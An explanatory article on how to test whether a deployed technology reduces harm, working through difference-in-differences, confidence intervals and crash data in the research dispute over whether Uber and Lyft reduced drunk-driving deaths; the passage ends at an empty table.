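# How to tell whether a deployed AI system reduces harm: causal inference and the dispute over ride-hailing and drunk driving

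## The claim that a technology saves lives, and what it would take to test it

Uber and Lyft are ride-hailing services, whose smartphone apps match passengers with nearby drivers, most of whom use their own cars. Uber carried its first paying passenger in 2010, and over the next decade both companies spread city by city across the United States. For most of its history, Uber has argued that its service prevents drunk-driving deaths, because people who can easily get a ride home from a bar are less likely to drive. *More Options. Shifting Mindsets. Driving Better Choices* (2015), which Uber wrote with the nonprofit Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), reported that alcohol-related crashes among California drivers under 30 fell by 6.5% after Uber's cheaper service, uberX, launched there. MADD (2025) quoted an Uber executive as saying, "We know ridesharing saves lives."

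Researchers who tested the claim reached three different conclusions. Anderson and Davis (2021) estimated in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* that ride-hailing cut alcohol-related deaths by 6.1% and all traffic deaths by 4.0%. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020) concluded in *The Cost of Convenience* that it raises traffic deaths. Frellick (2019), in *Ridehailing services may be driving up traffic deaths*, reported the increase as about 3%. Noli Brazil and David Kirk found no association between ride-hailing and traffic deaths in the 100 most populous US counties, as Mukherjee (2016) reported in *A New Study Says Uber Has Had No Impact on Drunk Driving*.

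Companies that deploy AI now make the same kind of claim. Robotaxi operators, for example, publish crash rates below those of human drivers. Ride-hailing is a useful test case because a company released software to one place after another, on dates it chose, and the harm in question is rare enough that chance can noticeably change the count. Outsiders have also had a decade to argue over it. But the Uber app matches riders with human drivers, so much of its effect on deaths comes through people's decisions about how to travel, while a robotaxi also replaces the driver. And developers often release a chatbot everywhere at once, which rules out the comparison between cities that the ride-hailing studies depend on.

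### Effects and counterfactuals

Suppose Uber launches in a city in January, and 36 people die there in drunk-driving crashes that year. The counterfactual is the number who would have died there that year without Uber. If that number is 40, Uber prevented four deaths, and if it is 34, Uber added two. The treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the number of deaths with Uber and Y(0) is the number without it. Nobody can observe Y(0) for a city that has Uber, so every estimate needs a substitute for it.

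Uber has sometimes surveyed its riders about the counterfactual. In the 2015 survey, 57% of users agreed that without Uber they would probably drive more after drinking, but people's guesses about how they would behave without the app are weak evidence. A poll that Uber (2026) cites is weaker still, because the 90% of riders who said that Uber has helped reduce drunk driving were only giving their opinion of its effect. The 2015 report also found that late-night weekend requests in Chicago came disproportionately from within 50 metres of places that serve alcohol. So drinkers do use Uber, but as Mukherjee pointed out, some of them might otherwise have taken a taxi, and in those cases the app took no drunk driver off the road.

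Researchers usually report an average effect over many places. The average effect on the places treated is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) across the cities that got the service, and it may not hold in rural counties that Uber never entered. Publicity tends to omit this distinction. In the abstract of a later version of their paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), Anderson and Davis put the fall in traffic deaths at 5.4% "in areas where it operates". Uber has cited a 5.2% decline for the United States as a whole, which it translates into more than 600 lives in a year. Uber's two figures are inconsistent, because US roads killed 35,484 people in 2015 and 39,254 in 2024, and 600 is less than 2% of either total.

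A test also has to account for chance. Anderson and Davis estimate how ride-hailing changed the monthly probability of a fatal alcohol-related crash in a census tract, a neighbourhood of about 4,000 people. In the half of tracts with the most ride-hailing, they estimate that this probability fell by 0.043 percentage points, or 6.1% of the average. The standard error is the typical amount by which chance alone would move such an estimate from one repetition of the study to the next. Anderson and Davis report a t-value, the estimate divided by its standard error, of −3.6, so the standard error is 0.043 / 3.6, or about 0.012 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from a fall of 0.020 points to a fall of 0.066, or between 2.8% and 9.4% of the average. Over many repetitions, intervals built this way would contain the true value 95% of the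 time, but only if the comparison behind them is sound, because a badly designed study with enough data will produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

A confidence interval that includes zero does not show that the effect is zero. Sean Mulholland, who studied 150 cities and counties with Angela Dills, told Clark (2016), in *Uber cherry picks data from study about drunken driving*, that their estimate for alcohol-related crashes was negative but too imprecise to tell an increase from a decrease. Headlines rarely include that caveat. Brazil and Kirk wrote that they found "no association" between Uber's arrival and deaths, but the University of Oxford's *Uber’s claims about making roads safer are challenged by new research* (2016) changed this to "no effect".

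### Two comparisons that mislead

The easiest test is to count deaths before and after the launch. The change in the count is the sum of two parts:

after − before = treatment effect + change that would have happened anyway

If 41 people had died the year before in the city with 36 deaths and a counterfactual of 34, a press release could correctly say that deaths fell by five. But other changes would have reduced deaths by seven without Uber, so Uber added two deaths.

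Many things besides ride-hailing affect drunk-driving deaths. *State of Drunk Driving Fatalities in America* (2026) reports that US drunk-driving deaths have fallen by almost 44% since 1982, a period that began decades before ride-hailing. But *State Alcohol-Impaired-Driving Estimates* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts deaths in crashes with a driver over the usual legal limit at 10,280 in 2015 and 11,904 in 2024, a rise of 16%. In California, Uber's home state, they rose by 45%, from 902 to 1,311. Anyone who used a before-and-after comparison to credit Uber with an earlier fall would also have to blame it for this increase.

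Local counts are even weaker evidence. The first evidence in the 2015 report was a 10% drop in arrests for driving under the influence in Seattle after Uber entered, but arrests also fall when police make fewer stops. Uber also pointed to a decline in drunk-driving crashes in Austin, where police figures showed 24% fewer in 2014 than in 2013. Months later the police corrected the data, and the drop shrank to 12%, according to an update to *Uber says drunk-driving crashes down in Austin since advent of ride-sharing services* (Selby, 2015).

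The other easy test sets cities that have the service against cities that do not. Uber made a claim of this kind in 2016, when it was lobbying to enter upstate New York: cities with Uber, it said, had 3.6% to 5.6% fewer drunk-driving deaths than cities without ride-hailing. The figures came from Brad Greenwood and Sunil Wattal at Temple University. As Clark found, they had studied only California, and their result was a reduction in cities where Uber arrived. Uber's wording turned it into a nationwide contrast between two sets of cities, and a contrast like that has its own unwanted part:

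served − unserved = average effect on the places treated + difference that would have existed anyway

Uber had reason to prefer large, dense cities with many young people and restaurants, so it did not choose cities at random. Those features also affect how much people drink and drive, which makes them confounders. A confounder is something that influences both where or when a company deploys a product and how much harm occurs. It can bias the estimate in either direction. A busy nightlife district attracts Uber and also produces drunk drivers, which makes Uber look more dangerous than it is. Good public transport may go along with heavy Uber use and also keep drinkers from driving, which would make Uber look safer than it is. These background differences can be much larger than the effect in dispute. In 2024 the rate of alcohol-impaired-driving deaths per mile driven was four times as high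 in South Carolina as in Massachusetts, and NHTSA warns against attributing such gaps to state safety programmes. Anderson and Davis left out tracts that Uber never reached because they tend to be less urban, which makes them a poor counterfactual for the tracts it did reach.

Comparing the change in served cities with the change in unserved ones removes part of both errors. Most researchers in this dispute used this method, called difference-in-differences.

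### How the United States counts traffic deaths

US studies of traffic deaths rely heavily on the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), which NHTSA has run since 1975. FARS is a census of fatal crashes, so it omits crashes that everyone survives. Under NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System Analytical User's Manual, 1975-2023* (2025), a crash qualifies if it involves a motor vehicle on a road customarily open to the public and someone dies within 30 days. The files give the time and coordinates of each crash, the type of road, and details of the vehicles and people involved.

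The measure of alcohol is the weak point. The field that Anderson and Davis used counts "drinking drivers", meaning drivers who had a positive blood alcohol test or whom the police reported as having drunk. A criminal charge alone is not enough. Any amount of alcohol counts, although the legal limit is 0.08 grams per decilitre of blood in every state but Utah. NHTSA estimates that 13,932 people died in 2024 in crashes where a driver had at least 0.01, and 11,904 in crashes where a driver had at least 0.08. Alcohol did not necessarily cause the crashes in either count. From 1999 to 2007 NHTSA mistakenly derived the field from everyone in the crash, so a drunk passenger could be counted as a drinking driver. In 2015 the cut-off for a positive test dropped from 0.01 to 0.001.

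The larger problem is that many drivers have no test result. In 2024 FARS had results for only 36% of drivers in fatal crashes, down from 49% in 2015. The share was 58% among drivers who died and 18% among those who survived, so a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian and survives is much less likely to have a blood test on file than one who dies. Police reports catch some of these cases, but according to the manual, the field may undercount drinking drivers. For its published totals, NHTSA fills the gaps by multiple imputation, using a statistical model to predict each missing blood alcohol level from the hour, the type of crash, the driver's age and record and, most importantly, the officer's judgement about alcohol. Counts from the recorded fields alone are smaller, according to the documentation for rfars, a software package for reading the files.

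A steady undercount would barely affect a study of percentage changes. If FARS missed a third of drinking drivers everywhere, every year, a 6% fall would still look like a 6% fall. But a change in testing that coincided with Uber's growth could distort the estimate, since fewer tests mean fewer recorded drinking drivers even if nobody drinks less. The share of drivers with known test results ranged from 8% in Mississippi to 86% in Montana in 2024, so local practice could affect the counts considerably. Partly for this reason, Anderson and Davis also estimated the effect on all fatal crashes, which can be counted without judging whether alcohol was involved.

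FARS has even less information on automated vehicles. NHTSA added fields for automated driving in 2019 but removed them from the public files after finding that police reports rarely contained the information in usable form.

### Safer per trip, safer city, fewer drunk-driving deaths

People on all sides of the argument switch between three questions: whether the product is safer per use, whether it reduces total harm in a place, and whether it reduces one kind of harm.

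A ride-hailing trip can greatly reduce risk when it puts a sober driver in a drunk driver's place. Marginal Revolution quotes an estimate by Levitt and Porter that legally drunk drivers pose 13 times the risk of sober ones. Whether ride-hailing makes the whole city safer depends on what all the other passengers would have done without it. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute cites a survey of over 4,000 residents of seven metropolitan areas in which only 39% said they would otherwise have driven, carpooled or taken a taxi. The rest would have gone by rail, by bicycle or on foot, or stayed at home. *Ride-Hailing and Road Traffic Crashes* (Morrison, Kirk and colleagues, 2022) also reviews evidence that ride-hailing drivers spend up to half their time without a passenger.

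An invented example shows how a small change in which trips ride-hailing replaces can determine whether crashes rise or fall. Suppose a sober car trip carries one unit of risk, a drunk one carries 13, and every other way of travelling carries none. If each ride involves as much empty driving as driving with a passenger, 100 rides add 200 units. If 10 of those rides replace drunk driving and 30 replace sober driving, they remove 160 units, and the city has more crashes even though drunk driving fell. If 15 replace drunk driving and 25 replace sober driving, they remove 220 units, and the city has fewer crashes. A real calculation would include more factors. Morrison and colleagues list many, including newer cars, tired or distracted drivers, congestion that slows traffic, and pedestrians near the kerb where cars pull over.

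A city can have fewer drunk-driving deaths and more traffic deaths overall, so a figure for one is no evidence about the other. Publicity often gives one as if it were the other. MADD wrote that ride-sharing had reduced "alcohol-related crashes" by up to 5.27% nationwide, a number suspiciously close to Anderson and Davis's later estimate for all traffic deaths. Despite its title, the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Additional research shows Uber’s role in reducing drunk driving nationwide* cites a 5.2% fall in overall traffic deaths. Another MADD announcement separates the two, reporting 627 fewer deaths in 2019, about 214 of them from drunk driving.

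That leaves some 400 deaths a year that ride-hailing supposedly prevented in crashes with no recorded alcohol, and a fall in drunk driving does not obviously explain them. The 2021 estimates have the same gap. Anderson and Davis report alcohol in about 30% of fatal crashes, so a 6.1% fall in alcohol-related deaths accounts for only about 1.8 points of the 4.0% fall in all deaths. It could account for the whole fall only if about two thirds of fatal crashes involved alcohol, and NHTSA's figure, after imputation, is 35%. Ride-hailing may prevent many sober crashes too, the gap may be partly noise, given how wide the confidence intervals are, or deaths may have been falling for some other reason in the places where Uber grew fastest.

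## Difference-in-differences, step by step

Suppose a ride-hailing company launches in some cities but not others, and researchers count alcohol-related deaths per million residents in the year before the launch and the year after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch cities | 10.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 |
| Comparison cities | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

Comparing the launch cities before and after the launch would show a fall of 1.0 deaths per million, while comparing the two groups after the launch would show 1.5 more deaths per million in the launch cities. Difference-in-differences uses the fall of 0.5 in the comparison cities to estimate what would have happened in the launch cities without the service. On that estimate, deaths there would have fallen from 10.0 to 9.5 per million. They fell to 9.0, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 0.5 deaths per million, or 5.3% of the counterfactual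 9.5.

In general:

estimate = treatment effect + (change the launch cities would have had anyway − change in the comparison cities)

The starting gap of 2.0 between the groups does not appear in this equation. Launch cities can be more dangerous for many reasons, and the estimate is still right if those reasons have the same effect before and after the launch. The risk of error comes from the bracket, because nobody can observe its first term.

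### What the subtraction assumes

The main assumption is parallel trends, which means that the bracket equals zero. A police crackdown in the launch cities in the same year would break it. If the crackdown alone prevented 0.3 deaths per million, the launch cities would have fallen by 0.8 without the service, and the true effect would be −0.2, because the estimate wrongly included the effect of the crackdown. Anderson and Davis worry about changes in enforcement, alcohol prices and drunk-driving penalties, and about changes in roads, vehicles and health care that affect how many people die in crashes of any kind.

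The economy could also bias the estimate. In the large US counties studied in *Ridehailing and alcohol-involved traffic fatalities in the United States* (Brazil and Kirk, 2020), unemployment averaged 8.5% in the months without Uber and 5.4% in the months with it. Uber spread while the country was recovering from a recession, and people with jobs tend to drive more. A recovery that affected all cities equally would not bias the estimate, but a faster recovery in the cities where Uber launched would make Uber look worse than it was. Researchers can check whether cities with and without Uber followed the same trend before the launch, but this cannot prove that they would have continued to do so if Uber had not launched.

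The method also assumes no anticipation, meaning that the service has no effect on the "before" figures. This assumption could fail if people change their habits ahead of a launch or if the service starts before the recorded date. In the 2020 study, which uses dates supplied by Uber, a launch is the start of the latest unbroken period with at least 25 active drivers a month. Any smaller service before that falls in the "before" period. If it had already lowered deaths in the launch cities from 10.2 to 10.0, the correct counterfactual would be 9.7 and the true effect −0.7, but the calculation would still give −0.5.

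Finally, the service must not affect the comparison cities, an assumption called no spillover. Suppose people from those cities also use the service when they go out in a launch city, and this prevents 0.2 deaths per million at home. Without the service, the death rate in the comparison cities would have fallen by only 0.3, so the calculation would again give −0.5 when the true effect is −0.7. If the spillover added deaths instead, the estimate would overstate the reduction in deaths. Anderson and Davis report that the median Uber trip was about five miles long and the 90th percentile about ten, so spillover is a serious problem between neighbourhoods but a minor one between distant metropolitan areas. They therefore measure ride-hailing in each census tract as a weighted average of trips from all tracts within ten miles.

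The choice of comparison cities can matter as much as any of this. *Vancouver and Uber* estimates what would have happened if Uber or Lyft had entered Vancouver. It includes comparisons with Seattle, Toronto and Portland, and with all the cities that Uber entered in 2013. The size of the estimate, and even its direction, depended on which cities were used. One remedy, also used in the study, is a synthetic control, a weighted average of many cities with the weights chosen so that the average tracks Vancouver's figures before the launches elsewhere.

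### Parallel in deaths or in percentages?

The calculation above assumes that deaths in both groups would have fallen by the same number per million. One could just as well assume that they would have fallen by the same percentage. Deaths in the comparison cities fell by 0.5 from 8.0, which is 6.25%. A fall of 6.25% from 10.0 gives a counterfactual of 9.375 for the launch cities. Under this assumption, the service prevented 0.375 deaths per million, a reduction of 4.0%, compared with 5.3% under the first.

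At most one of these assumptions can be true here, because they are equivalent only if both groups start at the same rate or the rate in the comparison cities doesn't change. When the effect is small, the choice between them can reverse the sign of the estimate. If deaths in the launch cities had fallen to 9.4, the service would have prevented 0.1 deaths per million under the first assumption and added 0.025 under the second.

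Percentages seem more natural for influences such as safer cars and better trauma care, which probably prevent a certain share of deaths and so save more people where more are dying. But the choice depends on a judgement about everything else that changes over the period, and researchers in the ride-hailing dispute have chosen differently. Anderson and Davis's regression measures effects in percentage points of crash probability, so it relies on parallel trends in levels. Brazil and Kirk used count models, which require parallel trends in percentage terms.

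### Many cities and many months

Real launches involve many places and many dates, so researchers replace the table with a regression. The standard one is called two-way fixed effects:

Y_ct = α_c + γ_t + β·Uber_ct + δ·X_ct + ε_ct

Y_ct is the number or rate of deaths in city c in month t. The city constant α_c captures everything about a city that stays the same over the period, such as its layout or a long-standing drinking culture. The month constant γ_t captures everything that affects all cities equally in a given month, such as a national recession or a holiday. Uber_ct is a launch-date measure, equal to 1 if Uber operates in that city in that month and 0 otherwise. X_ct represents other measured influences that vary by place and time, such as unemployment, and δ represents their effects. The error term ε_ct is whatever remains. The coefficient β estimates Uber's effect.

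With two groups and two periods, the regression reproduces the table. The city constants are 10.0 and 8.0, the constant for the "after" period is −0.5, and β is −0.5, so the model gives 10.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 9.0 for the launch cities after the launch. With many launch dates, β is a weighted average of such comparisons and can be misleading if the effect changes the longer a service operates.

Fixed effects can change the answer greatly. In Brazil and Kirk's 2020 data, counties averaged 8.2 traffic deaths in months with Uber and 6.1 in months without it. Some of that gap arises because the county-months with Uber include more people and more driving. After adjusting for miles driven, the death rate was still 13% higher with Uber (95% confidence interval 6% to 20%), which could be mistaken for evidence that Uber increases deaths. When Brazil and Kirk added county and month fixed effects, a separate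 straight-line trend for each county, and controls for unemployment and population, the difference shrank to 1%, with an interval from a 3% fall to a 6% rise.

Two of those adjustments could distort the estimate. A county trend removes any steady drift that began before Uber arrived, but Uber's use also grew steadily, so the trend may absorb part of a real effect. Adjusting for miles driven would normally be a mistake, because ride-hailing may cause extra driving and therefore extra deaths. It probably did little harm here, because Brazil and Kirk estimated each county's mileage from its share of the state's roads, and that estimate would barely change if Uber drivers added a lot of traffic in one city.

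The standard errors also have to account for correlation between months in the same county. A new police chief or a closed trauma centre affects deaths there for months or years. The Uber variable is also persistent, since it usually changes only once, from 0 to 1. If a county's unexplained deviations lasted a year at a time, 12 monthly readings would hold no more information than one. Treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, and many chance results would look significant.

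Researchers therefore cluster standard errors by place, allowing errors within a place to be related in any way and assuming independence only between places. Brazil and Kirk (2020) clustered by county. Anderson and Davis clustered by state, because events can affect many neighbouring tracts at once. Their largest sample has 2.7 million tract-months, but for estimating uncertainty it is closer to a few dozen independent observations than to millions.

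### Brazil and Kirk's 2016 study

According to Morrison and colleagues, the first peer-reviewed study of ride-hailing and traffic crashes was Brazil and Kirk's *Uber and metropolitan traffic fatalities in the United States* (2016). It covers counties in the 100 most populous metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2014, though some accounts, including the review by Morrison and colleagues, describe them as the 100 most populous counties. No public file of launch dates existed, so Brazil and Kirk took the dates from Uber's website and local news and coded by hand whether Uber was present in each county in each month.

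They examined three outcomes: all traffic deaths, deaths in crashes that involved a drinking driver, and deaths on weekends and holidays. The weekend and holiday count is a rough check on the alcohol measure, since people drink more at those times and the count does not depend on blood tests. CBS News' *Uber Doesn't Decrease Drunk Driving, Study Says* gives 2009 as the first year of the drunk-driving data. That would fit the follow-up study, which starts in 2009 because NHTSA had changed how it recorded alcohol the year before.

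Their controls included beer taxes and state laws on seat belts, mobile phones and licence revocation. Graf (2017), in *Assessing the Impact of Ridesharing Services on Public Health and Safety Outcomes*, adds medical marijuana laws, unemployment and the number of people working in the taxi trade.

Alcohol-related deaths are rare even in large counties, at about two per county per month in the later data, and many months have none. Brazil and Kirk therefore used Poisson and negative binomial regressions, which are designed for counts. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of the count equals its mean, while a negative binomial model allows it to be larger, as it often is with crashes. In both models, the effect is a ratio, so 0.95 means 5% fewer deaths than expected. Brazil and Kirk found no association between Uber's arrival and any of the three outcomes.

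### What "no significant change" leaves open

Brazil and Kirk found that traffic deaths in counties with Uber did not change detectably relative to deaths in counties still without it. Kirk said in an interview, "We found there was no significant change in the number of traffic fatalities," which appeared under the headline *Despite Uber's Rise, New Study Says Drunk Driving Remains Steady* (WRVO). The headline is wrong because the study measured deaths, not how many people drive drunk, and because deaths had fallen by about 25% over a decade, as Kirk mentioned in the same interview.

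The follow-up could have missed a fall of up to 5% or a rise of up to 6% in alcohol-involved deaths from 2009 to 2017. Its estimated ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.06. The whole country has roughly 10,000 drunk-driving deaths a year, so a nationwide fall of 5% would mean about 500 fewer. For all traffic deaths, the 3% increase that Barrios and colleagues' work suggests is well within the interval, and the 4.0% decrease that Anderson and Davis estimate is just outside it.

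The 2016 study was probably less precise, because it had much less data from after the launches. By 2014 Uber was in 88 of the 100 metropolitan areas, but it had been in only 30 of them for more than a year. If those 30 had an average of two years of service and the other 58 had six months, then with one county per area the study had about 1,070 county-months with Uber, against 4,767 in the follow-up. Confidence intervals narrow roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so the 2016 interval would be about twice as wide. By this rough calculation, an interval around an estimate of zero would run from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 12%. An interval anywhere near that wide would include every effect on alcohol-related deaths that Uber had claimed.

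Zach Graves of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a related objection in *No, a new study does not say Uber has no effect*, which R Street and Techdirt (2016) both published. Graves wrote that Uber arrived in most of the sampled areas in 2014, the last year of the data. Many cities were still trying to block Uber, its cheaper shared rides were not yet widely available, and few people used the service. Pew Research Center's *Shared, Collaborative and On Demand* (2016) found in a survey from late 2015, a year after the data ended, that 15% of American adults had used a ride-hailing app and twice as many had never heard of one. Graves adds that only 17% of users rode more than once or twice a month.

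Those figures imply that about 2.6% of adults were frequent users. If they had all driven drunk as often as the average adult and then stopped completely, drunk driving would have fallen by 2.6%. The largest possible reduction was higher in big cities, where use was concentrated, and Graves notes that young adults were more likely both to use the apps and to drive drunk. Even so, an effect of a few per cent would have been very hard to detect in the 2016 data.

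Brazil and Kirk largely agreed about the low use. In *New research challenges Uber's claims about making roads safer* (2016), Brazil said there might still be too few Uber drivers to have much influence, and that deaths might fall if Uber's share of trips grew. Kirk compared Uber's 450,000 drivers with the 4.2 million adults who drive drunk in a given month. That comparison is loose, because one driver can take several people home in a night while many others hardly work. They also suggested that people who have been drinking may not weigh the risks sensibly, or may know that an arrest is unlikely, and more Uber drivers would not change either of these.

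Graves's other main point was that deaths are a small part of the problem. Each year there are nearly 10,000 drunk-driving deaths, compared with about 1.1 million arrests for driving under the influence and an estimated 121 million episodes of drunk driving. Uber could reduce the episodes without a visible effect on deaths, especially if the people it takes home are not the most dangerous drivers. This is a fair point about the study's limits, but it does not support a company's claim that it saves lives.

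Uber made the same point about deaths in its statement to Mukherjee, and complained that county data might miss places such as San Francisco and downtown Washington. The complaint may have had some merit. In the follow-up, Brazil and Kirk kept only the most populous county in each metropolitan area, except in New York. That rule selects Alameda County, which contains Oakland, over San Francisco, and Fairfax County, Virginia, over Washington. If the 2016 sample followed the same rule, it left out two of the places where people used Uber most.

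Graves's positive evidence is weaker than the objections. For example, arrests for driving under the influence rose by 7.5% in Austin after Uber and Lyft left. A reader commenting at Techdirt put the underlying figures at 334 and 359 arrests in a month. Two such counts would typically differ by about 26 by chance alone, so a rise of 25 is unremarkable. The figures also compare Austin only with itself before the companies left, not with another city over the same period.

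The low-use objection also weakens Uber's own claim. If too few people used the service by 2014 to affect deaths nationally, Uber had no basis for saying at the time that it was already preventing deaths across the country. At most, it could point to California, its oldest and strongest market. The objection is weaker against the follow-up study, which runs to the end of 2017, when Uber operated in all 100 metropolitan areas. Uber took about six years to reach its first billion rides, in March 2016, and had provided ten billion by September 2018. Brazil and Kirk still found no average association with deaths, but their launch-date measure assigns the same value of 1 to a county with 25 active drivers and a county with thousands.

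## Why studies based on launch dates reached opposite answers

Other researchers who used launch dates disagreed with Brazil and Kirk, and with each other. Some found that deaths fell after Uber arrived, and others found that they rose. Nearly all of them used difference-in-differences, so the disagreement comes from which places they compared, which launches and deaths they counted, and whether they gave each place its own trend.

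### A cheap service and an expensive one in California

*Show Me the Way to Go Home* (Greenwood and Wattal, 2017) compared two services that Uber ran in California. Uber Black, a town car service, cost 20–30% more than a taxi, while UberX, whose drivers use their own cars, cost 20–30% less. Both make a ride easier to find. If people drive drunk because they can't find a taxi, both services should reduce deaths, but if they do it because taxis cost too much, only UberX should. The study found a significant drop in alcohol-related deaths after UberX arrived. It found an effect for Uber Black only intermittently, in large cities.

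An earlier draft of the paper, *Show Me The Way To Go Home*, gives the full results. It covers 540 towns from January 2009 to September 2014 and counts deaths in crashes where at least one party had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. The regression has a constant for each town and each quarter, but no town trends. It estimates that UberX reduced these deaths by 3.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 7%. Controlling for population, income, poverty, age, education and police numbers lowers the estimate to 3.2%, and matching served towns with similar unserved ones raises it to 5.6%. The estimated reduction for Uber Black is 1.4%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. These results don't establish that UberX, the cheaper service, worked better, because when both services are in the same regression, their estimates differ by 3.5 points, and the standard error of that difference is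 probably more than 2.

The percentages are also easy to misread. Many towns have no alcohol-related deaths in a given quarter, and zero has no logarithm, so Greenwood and Wattal added one to every count before taking logs. The 3.6% is therefore a fall in "deaths plus one". In a town with one death a quarter, it means about 0.07 fewer deaths, which is a 7% fall in actual deaths.

Adding one to the death count before taking the log can even create an effect where there is none. Suppose drunk-driving deaths fall by 20% across the whole state for reasons unrelated to Uber. In a city where they fall from 10 to 8, the log of deaths plus one drops by 0.20. In a small town where they fall from an average of 0.5 to 0.4, the same measure drops by only 0.07. If Uber serves the city but not the town, the difference-in-differences estimate of Uber's effect will be a drop of 0.13.

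In the draft, the estimated effect of UberX is about zero in towns of under 50,000 people and a fall of roughly 40% in cities of 250,000 or more. A fall that large is hard to believe, because most counties had had the service for a year or less. A Poisson model, which compares percentages directly and doesn't require adding one to each count, gives an estimated fall of 3.4%, with an interval from a fall of 19% to a rise of 15%. Greenwood and Wattal attribute the lack of significance to a delay of more than a year before the effect appears. But San Francisco got UberX ten months before any other county, so the estimates for places with the longest service depend on very few counties.

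The draft also reports no effect on Friday and Saturday nights or on holidays associated with drinking. Greenwood and Wattal attribute this to surge pricing, Uber's practice of raising fares when demand is high. The result is consistent with their theory that price matters, but also with UberX having no effect at all. If their explanation is right, UberX still did not help when people were most likely to drive drunk.

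A 2021 study of Houston found the opposite pattern. According to the Colorado Department of Transportation, crash injuries there fell by 23.8% on Friday and Saturday nights after Uber entered in 2014, and by 38.9% among people under 30. Injuries are more common than deaths, so chance affects their totals less. But the department gives no comparison city for either figure.

### A national study with two readings

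Dills and Mulholland (2018), in *Ride-Sharing, Fatal Crashes, and Crime*, cite a 2017 study by Peck that found less drunk driving in New York after Uber arrived. Their own study covered all US counties, month by month, from 2007 to 2015. They took UberX launch dates from Uber's website and newspapers, and measured fatal crashes per 100,000 residents. Their controls included income, unemployment, age, race, population density, and laws on marijuana and young drivers. Unlike Brazil and Kirk, they did not adjust for miles driven. Their model gave each county its own constant and straight-line trend.

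Uber's arrival was associated with a 1% fall in fatal crashes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 10% fall to an 8% rise. For alcohol-related crashes, the interval runs from an 11% fall to an 8% rise. Both intervals include Greenwood and Wattal's 3.6% decrease and an increase of the same size.

Dills and Mulholland suspected that the county trends were hiding an effect that grew as more people used the service, a problem the economist Justin Wolfers had pointed out in 2006. They therefore added a variable for the number of months since launch. In this version, fatal crashes rise by a statistically insignificant 3% at launch and then fall by about 0.5% a month, so the net effect is a reduction after about six months. This result is the main basis for their conclusion that Uber lowers the rate of fatal crashes.

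The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The same regressions show no significant decline in alcohol-related crashes, although the decline should be clearest there if Uber works by replacing drunk drivers. Another version estimates a separate effect for each year before and after launch. It shows that crash rates were already about 9% lower in the year before Uber arrived than three years earlier, and that they fell no further in the launch year.

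Dills and Mulholland also report that fatal crashes were 17% to 40% lower in counties where Uber had operated for at least four years. But UberX began in 2012 and the data end in 2015, so no county can have had UberX for four years. The estimate must come from counties where an earlier Uber service counted as the launch, and Uber served only ten locations by the end of 2011. An estimate from so few places is weak evidence of Uber's effect elsewhere.

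### Barrios, Hochberg and Yi: more driving and more deaths

Barrios and colleagues studied 2,970 US cities and towns with at least 10,000 people, quarter by quarter from 2001 to 2016. They got launch dates from Uber and Lyft and counted a place as served from the first launch of any of the companies' services. By the end of 2016, 1,199 places were served. The outcome was the log of one plus the number of fatal crashes, and the main controls were population and income per person.

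The estimated rise in fatal crashes after launch was 1.9% without city trends, 3.6% with a straight-line trend for each city, and 3.3% with a quadratic trend, which can bend. The estimates for deaths are almost identical to those for crashes. Barrios and colleagues gave the increase as 2–3% in the abstract of an earlier version and as about 3% in the 2020 working paper. The *Journal of Operations Management* published the paper in 2023.

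They converted the result into lives by taking 3% of the 32,885 people who died on US roads in 2010, which gives 987 extra deaths a year. At the US government's values for a life saved, that would cost between $5.33 billion and $13.24 billion. The calculation assumes that ride-hailing reaches the whole country and has the same effect everywhere. Their own results suggest that the effect varies, since the rise was about 7.5% in the largest quarter of cities and close to zero in the other three quarters.

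Barrios and colleagues argue that ride-hailing affects crashes through miles driven and the quality of the drivers. In 99 urban areas with traffic data up to 2014, miles driven on main streets rose by 1.8% after launch, and wasted fuel and hours of delay each rose by 1.6%. New car registrations rose by 3–5%, which suggests that people were buying cars to drive for Uber or Lyft.

Miles driven rose only about half as much as crashes, and Barrios and colleagues take the rest of the rise in crashes as a sign that the average driver got worse. But the traffic data are too imprecise to support that distinction, since states measure most roads only every few years and the figures for the years between are estimates. When the researchers estimated the effect on crashes in the same 99 areas, controlling for miles driven, they found a rise of 0.4% with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. With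 separate figures for each city within those areas, the rise was 4.3%.

They also found that after a launch, vehicles in fatal crashes were more likely to be fairly new four-door cars, the kind that ride-hailing companies accept. They found no such change for two-door cars, which the companies do not accept. This is better evidence that ride-hailing was involved, although a local boom in new car sales could produce a similar pattern.

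They found no fall in drunk-driving deaths after launch. Using data from 2008 to 2016, they estimated a rise of 0.5% when the model left out city trends, with an interval from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 1.6%. When the model included straight-line city trends, the estimated rise was 1.5%.

| Study | Places and period | Launch counted | Outcome | Place trends | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
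| Greenwood and Wattal | 540 California towns, 2009–2014 | UberX | Alcohol-related deaths | None | −3.6% |
| Dills and Mulholland | US counties, 2007–2015 | UberX | Fatal crashes per 100,000 people | Straight line | −1% |
| The same, with months since launch added | As above | UberX | As above | Straight line | +3% at first, then −0.5% a month |
| Barrios and colleagues | 2,970 US cities and towns, 2001–2016 | First service of any kind | Fatal crashes | None | +1.9% |
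| The same, with trends | As above | As above | As above | Straight line | +3.6% |
| The same, alcohol only | As above, 2008–2016 | As above | Alcohol-related deaths | None | +0.5% |

### How a city trend can turn a benefit into a harm

The county trends in Brazil and Kirk's follow-up study could have absorbed part of a real effect, and a trend can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose two cities have the same death rate for three years. Uber launches in one of them at the start of year 4. It has few users at first and prevents no deaths that year, then prevents one death per million residents in year 5 and two in year 6.

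| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
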